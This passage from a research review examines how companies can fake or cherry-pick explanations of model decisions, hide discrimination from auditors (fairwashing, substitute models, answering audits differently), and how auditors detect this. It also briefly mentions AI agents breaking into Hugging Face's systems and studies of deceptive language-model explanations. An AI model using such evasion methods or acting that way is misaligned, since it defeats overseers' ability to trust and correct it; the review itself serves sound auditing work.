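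The repaired network also differs from the one the company uses. If the deployed network labels an image of a dog containing the trigger "automobile" and the repaired one labels it "dog", an explanation of the "dog" label doesn't explain the "automobile" label. An auditor could run both networks on logged inputs and inspect those where the predictions differ, but Kadir and colleagues did not test this.

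The repair was tested against two attacks designed to get round it. One leaves the batch normalisation parameters unchanged and alters only the other weights. The other replaces batch normalisation with the repair during the attack. Both reduced the network's accuracy on clean images so much that anyone who checked it would notice. Accuracy fell from 91% to about 12% with the original normalisation, and to 37% and 47% with the repair in place.

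These results do not rule out a better attack. The repaired networks in the main experiments kept their 91% accuracy, so an attacker who starts from one and trains it on enough clean images might avoid losing half of that accuracy. An attacker can also choose a network without batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues found that backdoors work in such networks too, and they leave defending them to future work. Their tests cover only backdoors, not manipulations that change the explanation of every input.

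### Training on attacked inputs

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tested whether adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered inputs correctly, also protects its explanations from such inputs. They used CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 and Grad-CAM, and allowed the attacker to change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The attacker was adaptive, with attacks tuned separately for each defended network.

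Three of the defences, PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, are standard forms of adversarial training that don't take explanations into account. ATEX and CRC are designed to stabilise explanations. The attacker tried to make the heatmap show a square. Seven people helped to set the threshold for success by judging sample heatmaps. A dual attack tries to change both the prediction and the heatmap, while a map-only attack tries to change the heatmap but keep the prediction the same. All figures are percentages.

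| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, dual attack | Maps fooled, dual attack | Maps fooled, map-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 35.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MART | 74.6 | 38.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 3.7 | 22.2 | 30.8 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 1.3 | 31.1 | 38.4 |

Standard adversarial training prevented almost all of the false maps, although most predictions were still wrong under the dual attack. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 to 17 points.

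Hahnemann and colleagues also built versions of the three standard methods that train directly on false explanations. These versions took about six times as long and usually did no better. Two of the three performed badly against map-only attacks, which succeeded on 99.9% of the maps for one and 69.2% for the other. Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why the simpler training works so well.

A network that produced the same map for every image would also resist these attacks, so they compared the maps of clean images before and after training. With the standard methods, the mean squared difference was between 0.036 and 0.047. For comparison, a map counted as fooled if it came within 0.084 of the square.

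All of this concerns outsiders who alter the inputs of an honestly trained model. The study did not test backdoors or retrained models, and adversarial training gives no protection against a developer who wants a false explanation. Heo and colleagues' location fooling also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet50.

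## Detection when the auditor cannot inspect the model

Most of the defences described so far require the auditor to run an explanation method on the model, and several require its weights. A rejected applicant gets only a decision and an explanation, both from the lender's own server, and a regulator often gets little more. The lender can then mislead them without retraining its model. It can compute the explanation from a different model, or pick the most convenient of several true explanations. It can also give auditors different decisions from the ones its customers receive.

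### The bouncer's excuse

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a service that gives false explanations to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. Someone who hears this excuse once can confirm that they are wearing those shoes and were turned away, but not that the shoes were the reason.

A program can always find an excuse of this kind. Suppose each input consists of features $x_l$ that the service may use and features $x_d$ that the law forbids it to use. The service computes its real decision $y = C(x_l, x_d)$. It then chooses another classifier $C'$, which uses only the permitted features and satisfies

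$$C'(x_l) = y$$

and explains $C'$ instead of $C$. The condition concerns a single input, and exactly half of all possible yes-or-no classifiers on the permitted features satisfy it. The resulting explanation fits the applicant, matches the decision and mentions nothing forbidden. An honest service with a lawful model could have given the same one, so no analysis of a single explanation can expose the lie.

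Le Merrer and Trédan show how to do this with a decision tree, a model made up of a series of yes-or-no questions. The service deletes every question about a forbidden feature and keeps the branch the applicant would have followed. Suppose a lender requires an income of 20,000 from men and 40,000 from women. For a woman who earns 30,000, the only question left in the shortened tree is whether she earns at least 40,000, so the lender tells her that her income is too low.

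A man with the same income gets the loan and is told it is because he earns more than 20,000. No single lawful model could have produced both answers. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. Such a pair exists if and only if the decisions depend on a forbidden feature.

The auditor can use the familiar test of changing an applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, the classifier uses sex, and any explanation that rules this out is false. Explanations are easiest to refute when they are rules, such as "anyone who earns less than 40,000 is rejected", because a rule has to hold for everyone. LIME and SHAP scores describe one applicant at a time, so two applicants can have very different scores without any contradiction.

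To see how long the search takes, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit. They took 50 applicants and replaced the sensitive features of each with those of the other 49. If a share $p$ of such changes alters the decision, the number of pairs an auditor needs for a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed (%) | Pairs needed, as reported | Pairs needed, by this formula |
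|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27 | 2,555 | 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40 | 368 | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86 | 490 | 245 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27 | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25 | 160 | 106 |

The paper does not explain why its numbers are higher than those from the formula. It concludes that the lie is hard to detect in practice. That is true for a single applicant, and the service can also limit or block repeated queries, but even 2,555 pairs are little work for a regulator with access to the service.

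The search is also slow here because these networks rarely used the features. Changing sex and marital status altered about one decision in 370. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that stronger discrimination is easier to find. Let $P_B$ be the approval rate of the favoured group and $\alpha P_B$ that of the other group. If a member of the other group never does better than an otherwise identical member of the favoured group, the share of incoherent pairs is $P_B(1-\alpha)$. With $P_B = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.8$ it is 12%, and about 36 pairs are enough. This assumes that the whole difference in approval rates comes from the forbidden feature. If the auditor permits the use of marital status or address, a model that discriminates only through those features has no incoherent pairs.

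### A fairer substitute model

If many customers complain together, a lender cannot safely invent a new classifier for each one, because they could compare explanations. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that one substitute model can provide explanations for the whole group. In their scenario, the company explains a complicated model by handing over a simple one meant to imitate it, such as a short list of if-then rules. The usual measure of the imitation's quality is fidelity, the share of people for whom the two models give the same decision.

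Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{errors} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

The errors are the share of decisions on which the rule list differs from the original model, the unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance among these three terms. The search returns many candidate rule lists, and the company picks one.

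On the Adult data, the original random forest had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen rule list agreed with 90.8% of the forest's decisions but had a gap of 5.8 points. A tool that ranks features by their influence placed gender second in the random forest and last in the rule list. LaundryML could also answer individual complaints. For each of 2,634 rejected women, it found a rule list that agreed with her rejection and gave men and women with similar records favourable decisions at equal rates.

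In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a substitute made for one group of complainants usually works on other people too, so an auditor can't rely on it failing there. They used four data sets, four kinds of original model and four measures of fairness. Substitute logistic regressions with less than half the original unfairness had a fidelity above 81% on COMPAS and above 90% on the other three data sets, only slightly below that of substitutes trained without a fairness constraint. The results for people outside the group were similar.

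The substitutes can even have high fidelity to models they were not built to explain. Aïvodji and colleagues built one for a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, and its fidelity was 95% to that network and 93 to 95% to three models of other kinds. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that an explanation is honest, even if it holds for new people and after the model is updated.

### Comparing the substitute's errors across groups

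Overall fidelity does not show the direction of a substitute's errors. A substitute that looks fairer than the original has to reject some people in the favoured group whom the original approved, and approve some in the other group whom the original rejected. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test based on this asymmetry, called FRAUD-Detect.

Suppose the original model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Both substitutes in the table differ from it on 20 of the 200 decisions, so each has a fidelity of 90%.

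| | Honest substitute | Fairwashed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Approved men it also approves | 55 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Rejected men it approves | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Approved women it also approves | 35 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Rejected women it approves | 5 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Gap between men and women | 20 points | 8 points |
| Test statistic | 0.019 | 0.089 |

For each group $a$, the auditor calculates the substitute's true-positive rate $T^+_a$ and false-positive rate $F^+_a$, treating the original model's decisions as the truth. For the men in the honest column these are $55/60$ and $5/40$. The true-negative rate $T^-_a = 1 - F^+_a$ and the false-negative rate $F^-_a = 1 - T^+_a$ complete the list $C_a = [T^+_a, F^+_a, T^-_a, F^-_a]$. The test statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' lists:

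$$C_{KL} = \sum_{r} C_0(r)\,\log\frac{C_0(r)}{C_1(r)}$$

$C_{KL}$ is zero if the substitute makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. The auditor calls the substitute fairwashed if $C_{KL}$ exceeds a chosen threshold. The auditor needs only the decisions that the complainants have already received and query access to the substitute.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also present a theorem that a substitute for an unfair model always understates the unfairness, but their derivation supports this only when the error rates are equal in both groups. The substitute's gap is then the original gap multiplied by $T^+ - F^+$, so rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would shrink a gap of 20 points to 16 without any intent to deceive. When error rates differ between groups, the substitute may not understate the gap. For example, the honest substitute in the table reproduces the gap of 20 points exactly.

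By the same formula, a substitute with a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups would halve the gap, but $C_{KL}$ would still be zero, so an auditor relying on it alone would not detect the change. The substitute's fidelity in the example would be only 75%, so the auditor has to require high fidelity as well as a low $C_{KL}$.

In experiments with four kinds of original model and three data sets, $C_{KL}$ generally rose as the substitutes became fairer. When decision trees imitated a random forest on COMPAS, $C_{KL}$ quadrupled as the gap was halved. The difference was often much smaller. For logistic regressions that imitated a neural network on COMPAS, $C_{KL}$ averaged 0.143 at what the researchers call 5% fairwashing and 0.231 at 50%, with standard deviations of 0.044 and 0.104. For decision trees that imitated an AdaBoost model on bank marketing data,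 the averages were 0.035 and 0.034, so the test could not distinguish the two levels.

A company that knows the test can try to evade it by keeping $C_{KL}$ below the threshold. In an experiment on COMPAS, the original AdaBoost model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a high-fidelity substitute with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could reach was 0.107, half the original. But logistic regressions with only 5% fairwashing had an average $C_{KL}$ of 0.101 for this model, so the lower threshold would also flag roughly half of them.

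An auditor who wants to know whether the lender discriminates may not need the substitute. The auditor can calculate the lender's own gap among the complainants from their group membership and the decisions they received. But people who complain are not a random sample of customers, so this gap can differ from the gap among all customers.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* defines cherry-picking relative to a model, a search method and a ranking criterion that the provider has fixed in advance. A counterfactual counts as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under that criterion. In one example, a lender says that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes. It tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't tell her that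 changing only her gender to male would have been enough.

The lender can hide this by choosing afterwards between two standard criteria for selecting a counterfactual. Another invented applicant is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Of five valid counterfactuals, the one with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. If the lender instead rescales the features to a common range and picks the closest counterfactual, her gender stays the same, but her income rises to €26,000, her age rises to 31, and her job becomes permanent.

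The paper considers auditors with full, partial or no access to the explanation procedure, and concludes that their ability to detect cherry-picking is extremely limited even with full access. Legitimate choices in the procedure often affect the usual quality measures, such as the number and size of the changes, more than cherry-picking does. The paper recommends that providers follow a standard, reproducible procedure.

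### When the provider changes its answers for the audit

All these tests assume that the auditor receives the same decisions as everyone else. Research on manipulation-proof auditing drops this assumption. Its results are about manipulated predictions, not explanations, but they also limit what an auditor can prove from explanations, because LIME and Kernel SHAP calculate their scores from the model's answers.

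Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025) consider a provider that recognises the auditor's queries and alters its answers until both groups have equal rates of favourable decisions. The auditor can only check whether the answers look plausible. If the provider knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can give answers that are both plausible and fair. A public data set is therefore useless for this. They make the same objection to FRAUD-Detect, because its reference is the company's own decisions.

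An auditor can use a private data set with known correct answers to help detect manipulation, flagging the provider if it makes more errors on these cases than a good model should. But a manipulation that changes few answers causes few extra errors. If the two groups are equally large, closing a 10-point gap between them requires changing only 5% of the answers. A model with a 10% error rate would then reach 15% at most, which the auditor might have to tolerate. If the correct answers show no gap between the groups, then according to the theory the auditor has no chance of detecting the best manipulation, because making the answers fairer also brings them closer to the correct ones.

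In experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, a provider could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then set a detection threshold and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. The concealable gap shrank to zero for a model that recognises smiles, which is an easy task. In the other three experiments, the provider could hide some unfairness even from the largest audit.

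The auditor can do better with answers from a second source. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, a preprint they have since rewritten) proposes comparing the provider's interface for auditors with the one that ordinary users see. The two may record different information. For example, a recruitment service might give auditors an applicant's gender but include only a name on its public form, so an auditor using the form has to guess the gender and will sometimes be wrong.

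Let $q$ be the share of mismatches that such errors cause when the provider is honest. If the provider alters a share $\gamma$ of its answers, the mismatch rate rises to

$$q_\gamma = \gamma(1-q) + (1-\gamma)\,q$$

The auditor flags the provider if there are more mismatches than chance would explain. In a simulation on Adult, the auditor used a rule that guessed gender correctly for 94.2% of names, so $q$ was 5.8%. The provider turned 32% of women's rejections into approvals for the auditor, which made the model look compliant. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for the comparison and detected the manipulation 70% of the time. If the provider had altered 32% of all answers, the formula would predict about 43 mismatches instead of the 7 expected by chance, and detection would be almost certain. The provider altered only women's answers, which may explain part of the lower detection rate.

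This method fails if the provider recognises the auditor on the public interface too. It also fails if the auditor relies on the provider for the value of $q$, because the provider can then pass off its manipulation as ordinary error. An auditor might also find it useful to collect explanations that customers have received and compare them with those from the audit, but the study did not try this.

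Even an honest audit covers only the model that the provider shows. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how unfair a company's model can become after an audit of $B$ people if the company must keep only those people's decisions. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions could widen the gap if the company reversed them, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the $B$ people, the company can widen the gap by at least

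$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

if this is positive. Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with half of each group approved. The company could widen the gap by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 approved women, so $N = 1{,}000$. After an audit of 200 people, it can still create a gap of 80 points. This is a worst case, which assumes a company that can choose any decision for every person. In experiments with logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap grew less than the bound for an unrestricted company. The result again concerns predictions, and it describes a company that replaces its model once the auditor has left.

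### Proving that the explanation came from the model

Le Merrer and Trédan ended their paper by calling for cryptographic protocols that would let users check remote explanations. *ExpProof* (2025) provides such a protocol for LIME. The company keeps its model's weights secret but proves that a decision and its explanation both came from those weights.

The protocol uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short code that the company calculates from its weights and publishes. The code reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the company from later claiming that it used different ones. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly on secret data without revealing the data.

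Before any customer asks for an explanation, the company publishes commitments to its weights $W$ and to a random number. The network's architecture and LIME's settings are public, including how LIME alters the input and by how much. For each input $x$, the company then does the following:

1. It computes the decision $o = f(W, x)$.
2. It uses a cryptographic hash function to generate pseudorandom numbers, and uses these to make LIME's altered copies of $x$.
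3. It runs the model on the copies and fits LIME's linear model to the answers.
4. It publishes the decision, the explanation and a proof that both are correct for the committed weights.

Proving every step of the fitting would be laborious, so the company proves that the result is good enough. LIME's fit minimises a loss $P(w)$ over the coefficients $w$. Such a problem has a companion, the dual problem, and every valid solution $v$ of the dual has a value $D(v)$ that is no higher than the smallest possible loss. If the company's coefficients $\hat w$ and some dual solution $\hat v$ satisfy

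$$P(\hat w) - D(\hat v) \le \epsilon$$

then the loss of $\hat w$ is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Checking this inequality is much simpler than repeating the search.

The proof rules out both the bouncer's trick and a substitute rule list, because the company cannot take the decision from one model and the explanation from another. The public settings and the committed random number prevent the company from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient result. Since the input is public, an applicant can see whether the company has altered their record.

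If every decision comes with a proof tied to the same commitment, the company also cannot show auditors one model and customers another, or replace the model after the audit. Le Merrer and Trédan's paired tests then apply to the model used for customers. This works only if customers or auditors check the proofs and auditors repeat the audit whenever the company publishes a new commitment.

The proof shows that LIME returned the explanation, but not that the explanation reveals the reasons for the decision. The company can train a misleading model, such as a scaffolding classifier, before committing to its weights, and the model's explanations would still come with valid proofs. Publishing LIME's settings even helps the manipulator, who learns exactly what kind of copies the model has to recognise.

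Companies also have to cooperate, because only they can produce the proof. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe related cryptographic audits of fairness as more intrusive and technically restrictive than their own approach, and say that these audits have not yet been adopted.

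## What explanations are worth as audit evidence

Several laws oblige companies to explain automated decisions, so regulators and courts have to decide how much weight those explanations deserve.

### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that rest on the output of high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the current text on the European Commission's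 AI Act Service Desk. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

It is not entirely clear when people can start to use this right. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it left the general starting date in August 2026 unchanged, and that date covers Article 86. But the Omnibus also postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because, according to its preamble (EUR-Lex), standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed part includes Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 has no effect before December 2027.

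The postponed part also includes Article 13, which requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined a draft with almost the same wording. They concluded that it did not necessarily require explanations in the computer-science sense and left the technical meaning of "interpret" open.

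The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula is not. If the credit agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

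In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. The official commentary adds that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of any post-hoc explanation methods they use, which may be impossible for some models. A circular is only guidance, and the bureau can withdraw it without changing the regulation.

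The Court's ruling and Regulation B therefore require explanations to be true, and the circular comes closest to requiring evidence that they are. None of these texts prescribes a test of faithfulness. Article 86 does not mention accuracy, although a false explanation could hardly count as meaningful. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks for EU guidelines linking explanations to enforcement and redress in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

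### Why an opponent's explanation may be worthless

Bordt and colleagues think that post-hoc explanations cannot do what these laws require of them. They start by arguing that a developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has rejected an applicant expects the applicant to use the explanation against it. The bank therefore has no incentive to reveal anything that would support a complaint. It might lose trust by giving false explanations in a long relationship, but most applicants ask only once.

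The next premise is that an explanation serves its legal purposes only if it is true. An applicant who wants to contest the decision or do better next time needs to know what the decision depended on.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods measure different properties of the model. Researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model, but they have no standard for deciding which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

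This leaves the bank free to choose a convenient explanation, even if it never trains the model to mislead anyone. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues show how much these choices matter:

- On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model on that data set also worked for another, although both models had made the same decision about the applicant.
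- On a diabetes data set, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could still give clearly different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed.
- On a breast cancer data set, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

The last premise is that an examiner who can check an explanation doesn't need it. Checking that the explanation has anything to do with the model requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that can also test its decisions for discrimination directly. Access to the source code and training data doesn't change this, because the examiner would still have no grounds for saying that one reasonable choice of network or settings is right and another wrong.

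Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of individual decisions are either trivial or harmful when the parties have opposing interests. A regulator unwilling to leave a company this much discretion would have to require models simple enough to read. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this.

### What explanations can still contribute

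The argument doesn't apply to cooperative uses, as Bordt and colleagues say. A developer who suspects that someone has poisoned the training data can look for the trigger of an ordinary backdoor in the heatmaps, and gains nothing by choosing a method that makes the model look good.

An examiner can also recognise a false explanation even if there is no single true one. If an explanation fails the test of changing an applicant's recorded sex, a court can reject it without knowing which explanation would be best.

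Explanations can still help an examiner with query access decide what to test. A model with 99 features, like those for Communities and Crime, has 4,851 pairs of features and 156,849 groups of three. An explanation can suggest which of them to examine first, and the examiner can then change those features to check whether the model relies on them.

An explanation that names a forbidden feature is also better evidence than one that doesn't, because a company has little reason to invent an incriminating explanation. Suppose that 30% of models discriminate by sex and that, without manipulation, the explanation ranks sex highly for 90% of the discriminating models and 10% of the others. The table shows the probability that a model discriminates given its explanation, for different shares of discriminating models whose owners successfully hide the role of sex.

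| Owners who hide it | Sex ranked high (%) | Sex ranked low (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 5 |
| Half | 66 | 21 |
| All | 0 | 32 |

When half of these owners manipulate their models, an incriminating explanation is still strong evidence, but a reassuring one is much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. When all of them do, a reassuring explanation raises the probability of discrimination slightly above the initial 30%. An auditor would still have to confirm an incriminating explanation, since even without manipulation, explanation methods sometimes give weight to features that a model ignores.

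Explanations are stronger evidence when the auditor computes them. If the auditor chooses the method, the settings and the reference data, the company can influence the result only through the model. This removes most of the choices that Bordt and colleagues describe, but it doesn't prevent the company from manipulating the model.

### How people respond to misleading explanations

A misleading explanation does less harm if the people who read it notice that something is wrong. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students who had some knowledge of bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted it to avoid race and gender and to use previous jail terms and missed court dates.

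Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the preferred features. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it to some participants as a baseline. They also wrote, as explanations, three simpler rule sets that each agreed with the model on at least 97% of cases. They showed each of 41 students either the model or one of the explanations and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

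| What the student saw | Race and gender included | Preferred features included | Would trust the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1 |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 70 |
| Explanation with only the preferred features | No | Yes | 88 |

The students' comments confirmed that they mainly looked for race and gender. They distrusted the model when the explanation listed these features and usually trusted it when the explanation left them out, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are large.

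In a follow-up, six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. This suggests that reviewers do better when they can ask their own questions, although six people are too few to say how much better. In both experiments, the misleading part was the rule set that stood in for the model, and the model itself was not manipulated.

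Schneider and colleagues ran a larger experiment with less specialised participants. They recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded those who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer. The remaining 140 each judged 25 film reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative, with the words that supported the label highlighted. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the new one.

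Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct. The average was 3.74 for the classifier's real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant but very small, considering that anyone could check a label by reading the review. The classifier was right about 87% of the time, so some of the reversed labels were probably correct.

This experiment shows that people accept wrong labels that come with matching explanations, but not whether they would notice a false explanation of a correct label, which is closer to what a manipulated model produces. Because every participant saw highlighted words, the study also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label.

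*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) separated the effect of a deceptive explanation from that of a wrong verdict. Its 1,192 participants rated how much they believed true and false news headlines, before and after a language model commented on them. Some saw only a wrong verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. However, these explanations were fluent sentences, and a heatmap or a list of SHAP scores may be less persuasive.

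### Comparing explanations with tests of the decisions

An auditor can avoid relying on readers' judgement by testing the decisions. One common measure of outcomes is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower group's rate of favourable decisions by the higher group's:

$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{\min(r_0, r_1)}{\max(r_0, r_1)}$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two groups' rates. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* notes that rules often require at least 0.8. If a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.67. With samples of this size, the gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the margin falls to about 4 points.

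Changing only the sensitive feature instead tests whether the model uses that feature directly. The table compares these two tests with explanations for several kinds of model.

| Model | Outcomes by group | Changing only the sensitive entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that hides its weight on gender behind income and tax | Show the gap | Changes the score | Gradient map hides gender |
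| Bank that moves the weight from gender to title | Show the gap | No effect, unless the title changes too | Gradient map hides gender |
| Adult model that relies on marital status instead of sex | Show the gap | No effect | Correctly ranks sex low |
| Scaffolding classifier | Show the gap | Probably changes the decision, if the altered record looks real | LIME hides the feature |
| Well-made backdoor, tested on clean data | Look normal | Looks normal | Looks normal |
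| Model that approves both groups equally but counts debt more heavily against one | Look fair | May change the score | Can show the difference |

An auditor can detect the first four models by comparing outcomes across groups, whatever the models' explanations show. An unequal outcome does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that a lender is allowed to consider. But a model can be unlawful without using the sensitive feature. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against hiring requirements that did not refer to race but had unequal effects.

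The last row of the table is the best case for explanations. It adapts an example from *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which points out that a model can satisfy every standard measure of fair outcomes and still apply different criteria to two groups. Comparing explanations across groups could reveal this, but the survey concludes that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

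A company can also manipulate an outcome test if it chooses the data. With the approval rates above, a lender could leave 17 rejected women out of the sample it submits. The women's approval rate would then be 40 out of 83, or 48%, and the ratio would rise to 0.80. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* proposes that a supervisory authority with access to the full data set should test whether the submitted sample is representative.

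### What access the auditor needs

Testing a classifier's decisions requires only query access and suitable data, but auditors and companies disagree about whether that is enough. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to inspect and fine-tune the model, and to see its training data, code and documentation. Companies object that such access could expose trade secrets and personal data.

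In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what different kinds of access contribute to an audit. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small classifiers. For larger auditing networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internal activations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

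In the second task, a dishonest company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the predicted class did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. On average, the AUROC rose by 0.08 when the auditor also saw the logit, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

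These results support giving auditors more access when they suspect dishonesty, but they do not directly concern false explanations. The classifiers had only five input features, and the auditor was looking for a mismatch between the query and the response. A model trained to mislead Grad-CAM produces no such mismatch, because its activations do come from the image.

The third task, detecting lies by language models, suggests that detectors trained on known manipulations may miss unfamiliar ones. With full access and the most data, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from, but only 0.67 on other kinds. More data sometimes made them worse at detecting unfamiliar lies.

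Training records can reveal a fooling loss or triggered examples, which would be more direct evidence of manipulation than activations. But a dishonest company could remove both from the records before handing them over. The auditor would then have to retrain the model from those records and check whether the retrained model's explanations match the deployed model's, allowing for ordinary variation between training runs.

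Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that guarantee auditors access to the model. Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly does this for public authorities by giving market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and to the source code if other checks are insufficient. Independent auditors still depend largely on what a company allows. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

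### The lack of documented cases

Heo, Anders, Slack, Noppel and their colleagues built the manipulated models they studied, and none of them documents a company that trained a deployed model to mislead an explanation method. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* points instead to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them, and to reports that Meta's models behaved inconsistently under audit. The Volkswagen case shows that a large company will cheat a technical inspection when enough is at stake, but it did not involve explanations.

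The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that manipulation is rare. A successful manipulation leaves accuracy and explanations looking normal, and few outsiders have had the access needed to find one. Companies may also have had little reason to retrain a model to give false explanations, because a company that supplies the explanations itself can mislead people more easily by choosing a convenient explanation method or explaining a different model. Retraining becomes more attractive once auditors compute the explanations themselves.
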